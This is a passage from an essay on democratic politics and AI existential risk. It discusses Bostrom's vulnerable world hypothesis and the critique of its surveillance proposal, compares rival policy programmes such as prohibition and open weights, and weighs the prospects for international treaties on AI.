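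This suggests that each party should include supporters of several remedies, so that members can stay loyal without doubting the danger. American politics still partly works this way. Steve Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and Josh Hawley asked officials to study nationalization, while other Republicans want fewer rules. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polling suggests that this mix may not last.

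### Emergency and democracy

In March 2010 the British scientist James Lovelock told the Guardian that climate change might be as severe as a war, and that "it may be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while". His remark takes the logic of emergency further than the technocrats Swyngedouw describes, who leave elections in place.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest argument of this kind in the study of existential risk. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if nearly everyone refrained, a few people would want to destroy a city and would be able to do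 it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and some people would act destructively even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade.

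Bostrom argues that only very effective policing and strong global governance would protect against most black balls. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would analyze the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send a drone or the police. He considers a price of about $140 per person a year, or a little over a trillion dollars for everyone alive. Because a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, he thinks states might have to build such a system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry its own risk.

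Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at research centres in the same field, object in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that fear of extinction is an ideal excuse for the "Stomp Reflex", their term for a government's habit of using emergencies to extend its power. They point out that the United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and that parts of it still underpin American surveillance. The nuclear threat gave one person, the president, the power to launch a war that could kill tens of millions. They also cite a study which found that countries whose governments used more emergency provisions after natural disasters had more deaths, allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. But badly run states may be quicker to declare emergencies and worse at rescuing people, so the provisions may not have caused the deaths.

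Cremer and Kemp raise a stronger objection by asking who would run the surveillance. The armies, powerful states and very large companies most likely to make a dangerous technology also control surveillance, so a tag around a citizen's neck would do nothing to restrain them. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, similarly treat Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign of where using security thinking uncritically may lead.

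Cremer and Kemp are less fair when they call mass surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution". Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, lists ways that surveillance could entrench a tyranny, and says he offers no judgment on the overall balance. Still, he spends pages on how the system would work and says "almost nothing" about its drawbacks, because he considers them well known, so an official who wanted to justify mass surveillance would find plenty of support in his work.

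Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance also applies less to superintelligence than it first seems. Such surveillance is meant for weapons that a person could build at home, but training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could watch data centres instead of citizens. If better methods let a small group build a dangerous system on ordinary hardware, however, the case for watching everyone would return. People who fear a police state therefore have their own reason to support early controls on large developers.

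Cremer and Kemp note that many existential risk researchers dismissed bans as impossible, which left them choosing between dangerous technology and intrusive policing. Since then, MIRI and others have demanded a ban. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate on and approve proposals, because "choosing which risks to take must be a democratic endeavour." They expect voters to be more cautious than their governments, since few people will tolerate a serious risk of their own death. That is plausible for a new danger, though voters in nuclear states have lived with such a risk for decades and have rarely made it the main issue in an election.

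### Rival programmes

An agonistic politics of AI risk would offer voters programmes that openly hurt somebody. Several already exist, at least in outline.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, supply one that doesn't depend on stopping AI or speeding it up. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow such change. Many AI executives accept the first and neglect the second, which makes them technological determinists. Kapoor and his colleagues accept both. They expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organizations can change, and want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part and resilience is central. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares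 AI with electricity and the internet, and criticizes both utopians and pessimists for treating it like a separate species.

If institutions set the pace, people can change it by changing the institutions, so this view leaves more room for politics than a forecast of unstoppable superintelligence. But almost everyone can endorse "resilience", as they can "sustainability". It becomes a political programme once somebody says who will pay, for instance by proposing to tax AI companies to protect hospitals against cyberattacks. Resilience would also be a poor defence if superintelligence arrived quickly and overcame the bottlenecks.

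Worker vetoes already exist in a limited form. Since 1972, German employers have needed the agreement of their staff-elected works council before introducing technology designed to monitor employees. American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI. Supporters of open weights want developers to publish their models' internal settings so that anyone can download and run them, which would reduce a few companies' control over the technology.

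| Programme | Some supporters | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition of superintelligence | MIRI, Sanders and Casar | AI companies and investors; patients who might have got new medicines sooner |
| Public ownership | Sanders | Present shareholders |
| Worker vetoes | Some trade unions | Employers; customers, if prices rise |
| Open weights | Yann LeCun, the French company Mistral | Companies that sell access to closed models; victims of misuse |
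| Faster development | Marc Andreessen | Workers whom AI replaces; everyone, if MIRI is right |
| Resilience | Kapoor and colleagues | Whoever has to pay for the defences |

Prohibition is compatible with public ownership but harder to reconcile with open weights, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it.

MIRI's argument raises a difficulty for agonism. Opponents can respect each other's right to win partly because the loser can try again at the next election, which would be impossible after extinction. Someone who thinks faster development will kill everyone has little reason to accept losing to a party that promises it. Democracies usually take extra care with decisions that are hard to reverse, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority to change a constitution. A similar rule for superintelligence would make building it harder than banning it, since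 a later parliament can lift a ban. Supporters of faster development could object that delay is also irreversible for people who die waiting for a cure, and the debate over the rule would have to include that objection.

### Agreement between states

One country's ban wouldn't stop another from building. Bostrom doubts that states can wait for a danger to become obvious and then agree in time. Governments need years to explain why they want an agreement, answer objections, bargain and set up inspections. By the time one reluctant state agrees, another may have changed its mind. The superpowers all understood the nuclear danger, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. He adds that his hypothesis would also be satisfied if one superpower became dominant and imposed safety on everyone else. Mouffe warned against this world order, in which the strongest state treats its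 own interests as humanity's.

Open conflict has sometimes helped produce agreements. Cremer and Kemp cite the convention against changing the weather for military purposes. American forces had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt supply routes. Newspapers exposed the programme in 1971 and 1972, senators demanded a ban, and the United Nations adopted the convention in 1976. In the early 1980s, huge crowds in Western Europe and the United States protested against nuclear missiles, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy a whole class of them. But the weather weapon had never worked very well, and the change of Soviet leader probably did more for the missile treaty than the protesters did.

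Both agreements took about five years or more. *AI 2027* forecasts AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, so an agreement that takes as long could come too late. Governments acted faster on the ozone layer, signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Few companies made the harmful chemicals, and the largest expected to sell substitutes. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, which should make an agreement easier, but none of them has a substitute that promises the same power.

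China has no competing parties, so Mouffe's remedy isn't available there. China's participation would depend on what its leaders think is good for the country and for themselves. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, usually 67. No party is likely to have that many seats, so a treaty that only one party supports will fail. Critch and Krueger's worry about partisanship is most serious here.

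American politicians could respond by keeping a treaty narrow. Both parties might accept inspections of the largest data centres and a limit on the most dangerous training, while still fighting over who owns the companies, who gets the profits and what employers may do with AI. Mouffe calls this "conflictual consensus", in which opponents share some basic rules and disagree about almost everything else. Even a narrow treaty would need a public argument first, because negotiators who skip it may sign something their country won't accept. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 despite the Senate's vote the year before, and no president has asked the Senate to ratify it.
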